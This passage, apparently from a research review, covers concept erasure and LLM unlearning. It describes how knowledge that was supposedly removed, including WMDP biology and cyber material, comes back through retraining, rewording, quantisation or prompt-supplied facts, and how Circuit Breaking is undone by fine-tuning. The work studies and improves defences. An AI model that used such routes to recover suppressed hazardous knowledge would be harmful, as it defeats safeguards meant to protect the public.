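Correlation also causes a less obvious failure. Suppose a model represents the nurses and surgeons as well as anyone could wish, with one coordinate $Y$ for occupation (+1 for nurses, −1 for surgeons) and another coordinate $Z$ for gender (+1 for women, −1 for men). The covariances with gender are 0.8 for $Y$ and 1 for $Z$, and the best linear guess at gender is $Z$ itself. The LEACE formula therefore turns $(Y, Z)$ into

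$$(Y - 0.8Z,\; 0).$$

The remaining coordinate takes four values:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Surgeons | −1.8 | −0.2 |

The average for women is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 0, and the average for men is also 0, so the representation linearly guards gender. But anyone who knows that a person is a nurse can tell their gender from whether the value is 0.2 or 1.8. Before the erasure, the occupation coordinate was the same for male and female nurses, but LEACE had to add gender information to it to cancel the correlation.

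He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this is unavoidable. Let $q$ be the proportion of nurses. For nurses and surgeons respectively, let $c_1$ and $c_0$ be the covariances between the edited vector and gender, $m_1$ and $m_0$ the average edited vectors, and $z_1$ and $z_0$ the average values of $Z$. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X',Z) = q\,c_1 + (1-q)\,c_0 + q(1-q)(m_1-m_0)(z_1-z_0).$$

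Linear guardedness makes the left side zero. If the average vectors still differ between occupations, and so does the proportion of women, the last term is not zero. Gender must therefore covary with the vector within at least one occupation to cancel that term. In the example, the last term is 0.288 and the covariance within each occupation is −0.288.

Perfect nonlinear erasure has the same problem. If the edited vectors revealed nothing about gender within either occupation, the vectors for women and for men would be mixtures of the same nurse and surgeon vectors in different proportions. Those mixtures differ, and so reveal gender, unless the vectors reveal nothing about occupation. Independence between the concepts does not fully solve the problem. In the earlier three-coordinate example, an eraser could keep $Zs$, which is independent of $Z$, but anyone who knew $s$ could then recover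 $Z$.

He and colleagues measured the effect in 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. After LEACE, a linear reader did no better than guessing on the data used to fit the eraser. But given two random images with the same diagnosis, one with a tube and one without, an attacker who knew the diagnosis could rank the one with the tube higher 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Treated collapsed lungs also became harder to detect than untreated ones, which matches the table above, where the common combinations end up close to zero.

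Most of that 77% came from nonlinear attackers, which LEACE was never meant to stop. A linear attacker scored about 61%, partly because the eraser had seen only a sample of the data. When He and colleagues fitted LEACE to the same vectors they were attacking, the linear attacker scored 56% and 53% in the two diagnosis groups. So the effect the theorem predicts is real but modest here. On CelebA, attackers that knew the task label scored 86% to 90% after LEACE, but most of the attribute pairs were weakly associated, so these figures mainly confirm that linear erasure leaves nonlinear information.

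Their alternative removes the covariance with the attribute within each class and leaves the overall correlation alone. In the nurse example, this would preserve occupation exactly, and a reader could guess gender only from occupation. On the X-rays, a linear reader's score for detecting collapsed lungs fell by 4.2 points instead of 17.6, while the attacker's score within diagnosis groups stayed at 77%.

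Which version counts as erasing gender depends on the goal. A company that shares vectors for predicting occupation may accept that occupation itself gives a clue to gender, because removing every such clue would also remove information about occupation.

### Separating the world from the model

The model with one coordinate for occupation and one for gender meets the representation claim as fully as possible and draws both boundaries where people do. Erasing gender from it would still seem to fail. If we delete only the gender coordinate, a reader can still guess gender from occupation with 90% accuracy. LEACE makes gender readable within each occupation, and a perfect eraser removes most of the information about occupation. All three failures come from the proportion of women in each job.

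Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure interference by erasing one concept with LEACE and calculating the fraction by which the readability of another falls. If we measure readability as the share of variance that a linear predictor explains, the readability of occupation in the two-coordinate model falls from 1 to 0.36. The interference is 0.64, the square of the correlation, even though the two concepts have separate coordinates.

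Researchers can remove this effect by fitting and testing the eraser on equal numbers of male and female nurses and equal numbers of male and female surgeons, so that gender and occupation no longer correlate. LEACE then deletes the gender coordinate of the two-coordinate model and leaves occupation untouched. If interference persists in a real model after balancing, and a better eraser doesn't remove it, the likely cause is the shape of the model's representation, and only this kind of failure is evidence about the model's own boundaries. For example, the directions for gender and occupation might be so close together that noise obscures the difference.

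Some evidence suggests that the shape of the representation affects how much useful information survives erasure. Pont and Garth transformed the vectors to reduce interference between the unwanted concept and the task, then applied existing erasers. Accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose by about 22 points on average, while a similar amount of the erased concept remained readable. The correlation in the data hadn't changed, so it had not made the losses without the transformation unavoidable. Akbari and colleagues compared several language models and found that Obviliator preserved more useful information in the more capable ones, whose representations kept concepts better separated. We would expect this if models represent human concepts more distinctly as they improve, but the evidence covers only a few attributes, such as gender and race.

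Balancing the test data does not undo what the model learned from unbalanced text. Its vector for a nurse might still lean towards "female" when the biography says "he", and that lean would be a property of the model, not just of the dataset. But the lean is compatible with human concept boundaries as long as the model classifies the person as both a man and a nurse. To show that the model's boundary differs, researchers would need to find cases that it consistently classifies differently from people, such as male nurses whom it treats as women when it chooses a pronoun.

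## Recovering unlearned knowledge by retraining or rewording

Unlearning, unlike most concept erasure, changes a model's weights. The model may then stop answering questions about a subject either because the knowledge is no longer in the weights (removal) or because it is still there but the model no longer expresses it (suppression).

Early evaluations mostly looked at what the model said, which cannot show whether unlearning removed knowledge or only hid it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, defined removal precisely and devised a test for it.

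### When a fact has left the weights

Take the question of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948, but suppose it had been 1949 and the training text had said so. Training would have produced slightly different weights. Deeb and Roger count the fact as removed only if unlearning wipes out that difference, so that nobody who examined the unlearned weights could tell which answer the model had originally learned. If $\theta$ stands for the trained weights, $U$ for the unlearning procedure and $Y$ for the answer, removal means that the unlearned weights carry no information about the answer:

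$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0.$$

The definition works only for answers that nobody could guess from general knowledge. For example, anyone who knows what the WHO is can tell that it wasn't founded in the Middle Ages, and no unlearning method should have to prevent that inference.

A model can pass every test of its outputs and still fall far short of this standard. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove this for the last step of a language model, which gives every token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. With two tokens, scores of 2 and 1 give the first token a probability of 73%, and so do scores of 7 and 6. If moving the representation in some direction raises every score by the same amount, the model could store an answer it was meant to forget along that direction without changing what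 it writes.

More generally, suppose that a unit step in that direction changes each score by at most $\varepsilon$, ignoring any change common to all the scores. Let $\mu$ be the representation's average position along the direction for a given answer. Under the theorem's assumptions, the output carries at most $\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu)$ of information about the answer. The information in the representation doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$, so it can be large even when the output carries none.

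Reisizadeh and colleagues also looked for such hidden information in real models. They trained a small decoder on each layer of an unlearned model, using part of the forget set, and tested it on the rest of the set. On three benchmarks, the decoders recovered a substantial amount of content, even where the usual tests of the model's output indicated that unlearning had succeeded.

### Retraining on four fifths of the facts

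Nobody can compute the mutual information directly, because that would take many models trained on different answers. Deeb and Roger's test looks for evidence that it isn't zero:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could infer from one another, such as the year Juan Carlos became King of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out.
2. Split them at random into five equal parts, and unlearn all five.
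3. Retrain the unlearned model on four of the parts.
4. Test it on the fifth.

The four parts say nothing about the fifth, so if the model does better than guessing, the information must have been in the weights. How much was there? If a question has two equally likely answers and the retrained model is right with probability $p$, the weights supplied at least

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

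bits out of a possible 1. At 90% accuracy that is about 0.53 bits. At 50% it is zero, but this is only a lower limit, and a better attack might still find something. The test can therefore refute removal but can't prove it. For instance, Deeb and Roger expect it to fail if a method hides each fact in a different part of the network.

They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 157 four-choice questions in each part. The pretrained knowledge came from dates of twentieth-century events, academic subjects from the MMLU exam, and 785 WMDP questions chosen to overlap as little as possible. They tried RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. To avoid testing only one format, they applied unlearning to plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions.

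They then divided the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth part, after retraining, by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For pretrained knowledge, this ratio was at least 88% with every method, as long as the method reduced accuracy on retained knowledge by no more than 5%. A model that had lost everything would still get a quarter of the questions right by guessing, so if the original model scored 80%, the ratio would be about 31%, far below 88%.

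Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25%, retraining brought back most of the dates. The dates were still in the model's weights after it had become useless for other purposes, so the retain set probably doesn't explain why the methods failed to remove them.

The results were different for facts that the model had learned by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught it the birth years of invented people and then had it unlearn them. RMU again left most of the information in place, but after the other two methods the ratio was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birth years got at most 31% of the questions right after the same retraining, so there was little sign that any of the information remained after the other two methods.

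The first version of their paper reported that retraining did recover the birth years. A reviewer then asked about repeated names, and a few names did appear more than once, with different years. When Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, the recovery mostly disappeared. They suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easier to undo than what a model learns in pretraining. If so, a method that removes invented facts may only suppress ordinary ones.

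Later researchers also kept the retraining data separate from the test questions. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reuses the same 80/20 split and argues that methods resist retraining better when they also change the minor components of the model's representations. *RepSelect* (2026) keeps the two sets separate too, and extends the test from facts to tendencies. The methods it was compared with initially suppressed text about animal abuse as well as RepSelect did, but retraining fully reversed their effect.

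Some tests still don't clearly separate recovered knowledge from new learning. *BLADE* (2026) scores much better than older methods at forgetting fictitious authors, but its score drops after one pass of fine-tuning on the forget set. Because the forget set contains the answers, some of the drop may be ordinary learning.

### Retraining on related text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether an attacker without any of the forgotten facts could recover them by retraining the model on loosely related text. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to make a small model forget 200 questions and answers about ten invented authors. They then retrained it on some of this material, leaving out everything that mentioned certain book titles, and checked whether the model could produce those titles. In another, they tested whether a model could produce the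 name "Hermione Granger" after retraining on text that omitted her name but covered other characters in the Harry Potter novels.

After light unlearning, the missing words came back in over 70% of cases in both experiments. Recovery became harder as the unlearning went further. More retraining didn't always help. In the experiment with invented authors, recovery succeeded less often after about 40 steps of retraining.

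They also retrained models on public text. After retraining on general information about the main characters of Harry Potter, a model reproduced passages from the novels that it had memorised and then unlearned. For hazardous biology, they used general material from public articles, after checking that it didn't answer the test questions. In one example, another language model rated the answer 8 before unlearning, 1 after it, and 8 again after retraining. The answer rated 1 was barely coherent, though, so part of this gain may have come from the model regaining the ability to write sentences about the subject.

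Retraining can recover forgotten examples even when the retraining data excludes them. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied image classifiers small enough that they could also train a true control model without the forget set. The forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes, of a kind that classifiers tend to get wrong unless they have trained on them. After unlearning, accuracy on these pictures was about 50%, close to the control's. They then fine-tuned both models on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% with several unlearning methods, while the control's did not change.

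The information about those particular pictures was still in the weights, and ordinary training on other pictures made it usable again. Inference about aeroplanes in general can't explain the recovery, because the same inference was available to the control.

### Rewording the question

Unlearned models can also be tested without retraining, which changes the model. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, tested 13 unlearning methods on paraphrases, aliases, reversed questions and questions one step removed from the forgotten fact. For example, a model that has forgotten who Prince Charles's son is shouldn't be able to answer "When was Prince Charles's son born?"

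They conclude that existing methods erase only the exact wording. But their figures suggest that in at least some cases the methods hardly worked on the original wording either. After Llama-2-7B was trained with gradient ascent to forget 200 answers about invented authors, it still gave the correct answers an average probability of 83% in the original wording and 60% in a paraphrase. A model never trained on those answers gave them 15% and 12%.

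Another method trained the model to say that it didn't know, and this did change its answers. Their overlap with the correct answers fell to 37%, slightly below the 40% for a model that had never learned them. But the trained model still gave the correct answers a probability of 87%, so it had mostly learned to say something else.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, measured which words in a question an answer depended on by deleting them one at a time. In questions about news articles, answers that models retained after unlearning depended on the same words as before in 70% of cases, compared with 35% for forgotten answers. Unlearning seems to have broken the connection between the key words and the answer, while much of the underlying knowledge remained. Changing only the prompt recovered on average 51% of the forgotten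 answers about news and 31% of those about Harry Potter, though a few of these successes may have been luck because each question was tried several times.

Questions that need several steps of reasoning can also recover unlearned knowledge. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned single facts into six types of such question and applied six unlearning methods to three models. The table shows how much of its original accuracy Llama-3.1-8B lost on three kinds of question. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains the model to avoid the answers it is meant to forget, and the task-vector method subtracts the weight changes from overtraining on the forget set.

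| Method | Direct question | Chain of two facts | Elimination of alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72% | 83% | 33% |
| NPO | 72% | 61% | 31% |
| Task vector | 59% | 64% | 35% |
| RMU | 22% | 33% | 81% |

Gradient ascent and RMU produced different patterns of damage in the same model. RMU mostly damaged answers to questions that require reasoning by elimination, and did much less damage to answers to direct questions. Someone who saw only the gradient ascent results might conclude that the model stores knowledge for reasoning by elimination separately. If the model's own divisions determined which questions survived, we would expect the pattern to depend less on the method.

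An indirect question may also take less knowledge to answer correctly than a direct one. One benchmark question asks on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship. A model that had forgotten he was French could still guess "Europe" from his name. Qian and colleagues compare each unlearned model with the original, so their results don't show how many questions a model that never learned the facts would answer correctly.

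Their most telling recovery method was quantisation, because it supplies no facts. It stores each weight with less precision, usually to save memory. After gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, quantisation restored 86% of the direct answers the model had lost and 89% of the indirect ones. Unlearning had apparently moved the weights so little that rounding undid the change. With RMU, the figures were 59% and 76%. Siddiqui and colleagues found no such effect in their image classifiers, possibly because unlearning changes each weight more in a small network.

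### One category or one mask

These recoveries show that the methods did not remove the knowledge, but they are hardly evidence that the model's concepts differ from human ones. Some of them might seem to suggest that the model shares human boundaries. If retraining on part of a category restores knowledge of the rest, perhaps the model groups the parts together, as people do.

A simpler possible explanation is that unlearning makes a single change that stops the model from expressing any of the facts in the forget set. Retraining on some of the facts would then reverse that change and recover the others too, however the model had organised them before unlearning.

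Several results fit this better. In Deeb and Roger's MMLU test, the retraining questions came from four groups of subjects and the test questions from a fifth, chosen to share little information with them. Retraining on the four groups restored knowledge of the fifth, although people wouldn't put all five in one category. Siddiqui and colleagues similarly found that knowledge of forgotten pictures returned whether the pictures all showed aeroplanes or came from every class.

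In another experiment, Deeb and Roger taught a model the birth years of invented people by changing only the first half of its layers. They then changed only the second half, to suppress the birth years of some of these people but keep those of others. Since the first half stayed frozen during this step, the information had to remain in the model. Accuracy was then 35% on the suppressed birth years and 82% on the rest. Retraining on some of the suppressed birth years quickly raised accuracy on the other suppressed ones to 83%. The people in the forget set differed from the rest only in having been chosen for it, so the unlearning itself had created the group whose birth years came back together.

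Hu and colleagues found some contrary evidence in a simplified experiment with pairs of keywords. Retraining on one keyword recovered the other more easily when the two had been more strongly correlated in the data. So the model's learned associations affected how easily knowledge was recovered, although those associations needn't have matched a category.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could hide facts in groups that cut across the categories. One round of unlearning would hide facts about cake and car engines, and a second round, with a different mask, would hide facts about bread and car brakes. The researchers would then retrain the model on some of the cake facts. Knowledge of engines should return if recovery depends on lifting the mask, whereas knowledge of bread should return if it depends on the model's own grouping. A second copy of the model, with bread and engines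 swapped, would check that neither is easier to recover, and a model that never learned any of these subjects would show how much of the gain is new learning.

Even this design has a weakness. A mask may work by recognising a text's topic, as RMU's seems to, in which case it would follow whatever topics the model can tell apart. If knowledge about bread returned, this might show only how the model sorts text about food, rather than how it stores what it knows about baking.

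### Methods that resist recovery

If unlearning fails because the model's knowledge doesn't follow human concept boundaries, a more effective procedure applied to the same examples shouldn't help much. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) comes close to testing this by comparing ways of updating the weights with the same forget set and unlearning loss. Standard updates adjust each weight separately, while spectral updates take account of the structure of a whole weight matrix.

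After unlearning, the models were retrained on a random tenth of the forget set. Recovery was measured by how short an opening a model needed to reproduce the rest of an answer. For every loss, the model unlearned with spectral updates recovered less than the one unlearned with standard updates. With NPO, it stayed close to a model that had never trained on the forget set. Since the category and examples were the same, the additional recovery under standard updates must have come from the update method.

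A more drastic approach is to start again with new weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began by showing why outputs alone are a poor guide to whether knowledge has been removed. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another, the "oracle", on English only. They then trained two students to imitate the oracle's outputs, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both students ended up responding almost exactly as the oracle did to both Korean and English text.

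When all three models were then trained on Korean, the student that had started from the bilingual model learned it much faster, while the other student was about as slow as the oracle. The same thing happened with arithmetic, where the oracle had learned addition and subtraction but not multiplication or division. The two students behaved alike before this retraining, so any test of how they sorted inputs would have given the same result for both. They relearned at different speeds because of what earlier training had left in the weights.

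In practice nobody has an oracle to imitate, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with a model that had undergone ordinary unlearning. A student with random weights still learned the wanted behaviour, and was much slower to relearn what the unlearning had suppressed. In some cases it was nearly as slow as the oracle. Training a student from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model partially and then repairing it by imitation. The damaged weights are

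$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ determines how much of the old model to give up. Resistance to relearning increased with $\alpha$, and so did the cost of the repair. At its strongest, this method matched a model trained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computation.

These are the same categories that ordinary unlearning had failed to remove, so this is good evidence that the methods caused those failures. It is weaker evidence about how the original model stored its knowledge. The student started with random weights and never contained any Korean, so its success doesn't show that anyone could have cut Korean out of the bilingual model. That model may have had a clear category for Korean but spread its knowledge of the language across weights that English also used. The result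 does show that a model can have English without Korean, and that a small labelled sample was enough to specify the difference.

Siddiqui and colleagues found that retraining could generally reverse unlearning methods that moved the weights only a little from the original. For some of these methods, a model with weights halfway between the original and the unlearned ones still worked well, whereas accuracy collapsed halfway between the original and a model retrained from scratch. They therefore proposed two methods that push the weights further from the original. One adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retain set, and the other uses a loss term that rewards distance from the original weights. Both resisted retraining much better than earlier methods, though the most resistant models also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

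Distance can't be the whole explanation, since a network could move far in directions unrelated to the forgotten pictures. But this noise isn't aimed at any category, so its success suggests that the earlier methods left most of the original network undisturbed. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) similarly mixes random weights into the model repeatedly.

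Other methods change the model's internal representations. Reisizadeh and colleagues train a model against decoders that try to read the forgotten content from its layers. After retraining on a small part of a set of news articles, their model reproduced 61% less of the text than a model trained with an earlier method designed to resist retraining, but it scored only 19% lower on questions about the articles. *Cascade* (Yu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) combines changes to internal activations with a penalty on the forgotten answers, and reports less recovery when the questions are reworded.

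The evidence is less clear for hazardous subjects, whose boundaries are harder to draw than the one between English and Korean. Lee and colleagues applied their partial-damage method to the WMDP subjects in Gemma-2-2B, a model with two billion parameters. The method slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, but the model's general knowledge score fell by about 5%, and some existing methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to the repair stage, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. This is plausible, and a developer with more computing power could test it by running a full repair. If the drop persisted, it would more likely be because general knowledge depends on the hazardous subjects than because the method is weak.

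## Knowledge a model can work out again

A model could work out some facts again even if unlearning removed them completely from its weights. Wei, Niu and colleagues (*Do LLMs Really Forget?*, 2025) give the example of a model that has to forget that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If the model retains the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, it can easily deduce that Mount Fuji is a volcano.

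A better unlearning method could remove a fact that a model still stores in its weights. But if the model can infer the fact from other things it knows, the method would also have to remove some of that other knowledge or damage the model's reasoning.

We can put a number on how much of the premises must go. Let $Y$ be the answer to be forgotten, $P$ the premises, and $M$ the model after unlearning. Then

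$$H(Y\mid M) \le H(P\mid M) + H(Y\mid P).$$

Someone with the model can find out the premises and then infer the answer, so their uncertainty about the answer can't exceed the total uncertainty of the two steps. Suppose half the mountains on a list are volcanoes, and anyone who knows the premises about a mountain can classify it with 95% confidence. Then $H(Y\mid P)$ is about 0.29 bits. To make the model no more useful than a coin toss, a method must raise $H(Y\mid M)$ to 1 bit, so it must leave at least 0.71 bits of uncertainty about the premises. This holds for any method, including training a new model.

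The premises that let a model work out removed knowledge usually have other uses. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives a simplified example in which a tiger is a big, striped cat and a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. A model that forgets tigers perfectly still needs "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras, so anyone can restore the concept of a tiger by describing one. Removing "striped" would make that harder, but it would also damage the model's knowledge of zebras. Both outcomes look like failed removal, even though the model in the example divides animals exactly as people do.

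### Measuring what the remaining facts imply

To measure how far a model's other knowledge gives away a forgotten fact, Wei and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Choose 200 facts that the model knows from YAGO3-10, a database of over a million facts drawn largely from Wikipedia.
2. Unlearn them, then ask the model about related facts, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as the possible answers.
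3. Collect the facts that it affirms with enough confidence and that could link the subject of the forgotten fact to its object in at most three steps.
4. Have a stronger language model rate, from 0 to 5, how well the forgotten fact follows from the collected facts alone.

If $s_0$ is the rating before unlearning and $s_1$ the rating afterwards, the effectiveness of the unlearning is the average of $(s_0-s_1)/s_0$. It is 1 if nobody could infer any of the facts after unlearning, and 0 if unlearning made no difference.

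They tested five unlearning methods on two models with seven and eight billion parameters. In most settings, unlearning was at least 20% less effective by this measure than when the judge was given only the model's confidence in the target fact. For example, unlearning seemed to remove from one model the fact that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But the model still linked the firm to Brookfield Office Properties, and still contained the fact that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge could infer the target fact from these two links, although the inference is far from certain.

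Their results also show that it is hard to remove the premises selectively. The settings that left at least 80% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts unchanged all had an effectiveness of 0.59 or less. The two settings with an effectiveness above 0.9 changed at least 39% of those answers. Wei and colleagues report that the supporting facts largely survived wherever the neighbouring facts did, but their figures include exceptions, such as one method that preserved 94% of the neighbouring answers and only 6% of the supporting facts. This gap may be partly because a supporting fact counted as preserved only if the model was confident of it, whereas a neighbouring answer just had to stay the same.

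The judge did the reasoning in this study, so the scores show what a clever user could infer from the model's answers, though the model itself might never make that inference. The study also had no control. A model that had never read who designed Brookfield Place might know the same supporting facts and get the same rating, in which case the unlearned model would fully meet the usual definition of unlearning.

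### Models that never learned the subject

The best control is a model whose developers left the subject out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several such models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of text. To exclude the kind of biology that the WMDP questions cover, they used a filter that flagged every document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms. The strong version discarded every flagged document, 8% to 10% of the total. The weak version did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and let about half through.

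The table gives the models' accuracy. O'Brien and colleagues dropped WMDP questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the second test, the model had to judge each option separately, so it couldn't compare them. Guessing would give 25% in both tests.

| Training data | WMDP biology, options shown together | WMDP biology, options judged separately | Average of four general tests |
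|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models therefore had about the same general ability as the unfiltered model, but showed almost no knowledge of the target subject on the harder test.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the subject to the filtered models. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers, over ten times as much as safeguards added after training did. The papers included the ones the experts had used to write the test questions. So a model that has to learn this subject from scratch learns it slowly, even from excellent material. If an unlearned model regains it within a few hundred steps, the knowledge was almost certainly still there.

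In a second comparison, the models were fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles that had nothing to do with biology. Some of the unfiltered models had a safeguard called Circuit Breaking, which scrambles a model's activations when they represent the unwanted subject. The fine-tuning quickly made this safeguard ineffective, but didn't improve the filtered models' scores at all. Since the articles didn't teach biology, the knowledge they exposed was already in the unfiltered models' weights.

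Every recovery experiment needs a filtered model as a control. The gap between the unlearned model and the filtered one after the same retraining is a rough estimate of how much the unlearned model had kept. The estimate may be too high if the filter also removed background knowledge that would have helped the control learn. Such controls are expensive, which helps explain why most unlearning studies don't include one. The contract for the computing power used to pretrain the *Deep Ignorance* models cost $476,000.

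### What a filter misses

A filtered model may also know something about the subject because the filter let relevant text through, which is easy to mistake for inference. On a test set of scientific papers and web pages, the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* flagged 98% of the documents about the target subject, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about that subject. On scientific papers alone, 58% of the flagged documents were. For example, advice to cover your cough to avoid spreading pathogens contains a flagged word. A list of technical terms is evidently a poor way to define this category. The classifier is meant to define it better, but its training labels for web pages came from another language model, so there was no exact boundary to check it against.

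But the inaccuracy did little harm. The strong and weak filters used different boundaries and had similar effects on the target subject. Discarding a harmless document does little damage if other documents contain the same information. Filtering can therefore remove a category without a precise boundary, as long as the filter removes too much rather than too little and there is plenty of other text.

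Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, had a more modest result in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They removed documents from the pretraining data that a classifier flagged as containing harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, filtering removed a third of the knowledge that the test could detect. It caused no significant drop on tests of harmless chemistry and biology, or of prose and code.

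The other two thirds might have come from harmful documents that the filter missed, or from ordinary science that implies some of the answers. Chen and colleagues did not separate these explanations, and left fine-tuning and prompting for later research. Their results with a second classifier, a large language model given written instructions about what counted as harmful, suggest that missed documents are a serious possibility. This classifier was the best of six at recognising artificial examples, but when they used it as an additional check on real training data, the filter no longer reduced harmful knowledge. They suspect that real documents differ from the artificial ones, and that harm is too nuanced to define in a simple prompt.

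GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. Because models can learn this much from stray passages, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing individual tokens. They tried to exclude medicine from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters while keeping biology. After document filtering, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. After token filtering, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computation.

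Both models' training data still included biology, so most of what survived document filtering must have come from medical passages in other documents rather than from inference. Part of the difference may be vocabulary, since predicting medical text requires knowing medical words. The filtered models also did little better than guessing on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology. Medicine depends heavily on biology, but models of this size evidently couldn't work out medical knowledge from biology.

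Filtering training data doesn't always work. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite an attempt that was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss models. They also conclude from the studies so far that filtering works better for whole scientific fields than for niche topics. We would expect this if models can infer a niche topic from the rest of its field, but the studies used different filters, and developers often don't report how much they removed. The datasets are so large that developers have to use cheap, imperfect filters, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) gives this as a reason to set aside part of the network for the unwanted knowledge instead.

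### Supplying the information in the prompt

A user can also give a model the missing facts directly. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. They chose questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models performed well when the prompt included the abstract. Shumailov and colleagues call supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt "ununlearning" and point out that it works even against exact unlearning.

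The filtered models had lost many facts about viruses but could still answer questions about a passage on viruses, although these questions required little more than careful reading.

Adding Circuit Breaking to the filtered models stopped them from using the abstracts. For this to work, the models' activations had to distinguish the forbidden subject from others. A model can therefore learn to sort text by a category even when it knows very little of what the category contains. The combination still failed when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models before supplying the abstracts.

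### Reinventing an algorithm

Unlearning could test a model's inventiveness if the model can rebuild what it has lost. In *Unlearning as Ablation*, Yang (2025) proposes removing a theorem or algorithm, then checking whether the model can derive it again from permitted axioms and tools. To rule out recall, the removal would have to cover the result's "forget-closure", which includes every paraphrase of the result, the intermediate results that lead to it, and any chain of facts that implies it.

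This is nearly the opposite of what most people want from unlearning. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), for instance, requires a model to forget a paper's claims in any wording while keeping the earlier findings that the paper cites. The two aims conflict whenever a claim follows from the earlier findings. In experimental science it often doesn't, because the claim depends on the results of a new experiment.

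Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, turned Yang's proposal into an experiment. They used 20 classic algorithms and three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and made each model forget one algorithm at a time. They then gave it a programming problem whose solution would run fast enough only if it used that algorithm or an equally efficient one. The model could run code, and after each failure it got feedback from a second copy of itself. Some prompts also contained a general hint or a step-by-step explanation.

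The table shows how often one of the models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, succeeded with seven of the algorithms.

| Algorithm | Purpose | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huffman | Compressing data | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Dijkstra | Finding shortest paths | 56% | 70% | 86% |
| Euclid | Finding greatest common divisors | 38% | 59% | 87% |
| Prim | Connecting points at the lowest cost | 0% | 10% | 100% |
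| Moore | Finding a majority element in a list | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt | Searching text | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| Strassen | Multiplying matrices | 0% | 0% | 25% |

Without hints, nine of the 20 algorithms were never recovered by any model. The other 11 mostly had a simple structure or central idea. Being short wasn't enough, since Moore's algorithm takes only a few lines but depends on a trick that is easy to miss. With step-by-step hints, two of the three models recovered all 20 at least once.

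The unlearning may not have removed the algorithms. It first trained the model to refuse questions about the target, then rewarded readable answers that revealed nothing about it. Afterwards, 90% to 96% of answers to test questions did this, but a model could achieve that by learning to withhold the knowledge. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge may remain, and treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper limit on what the models could reinvent.

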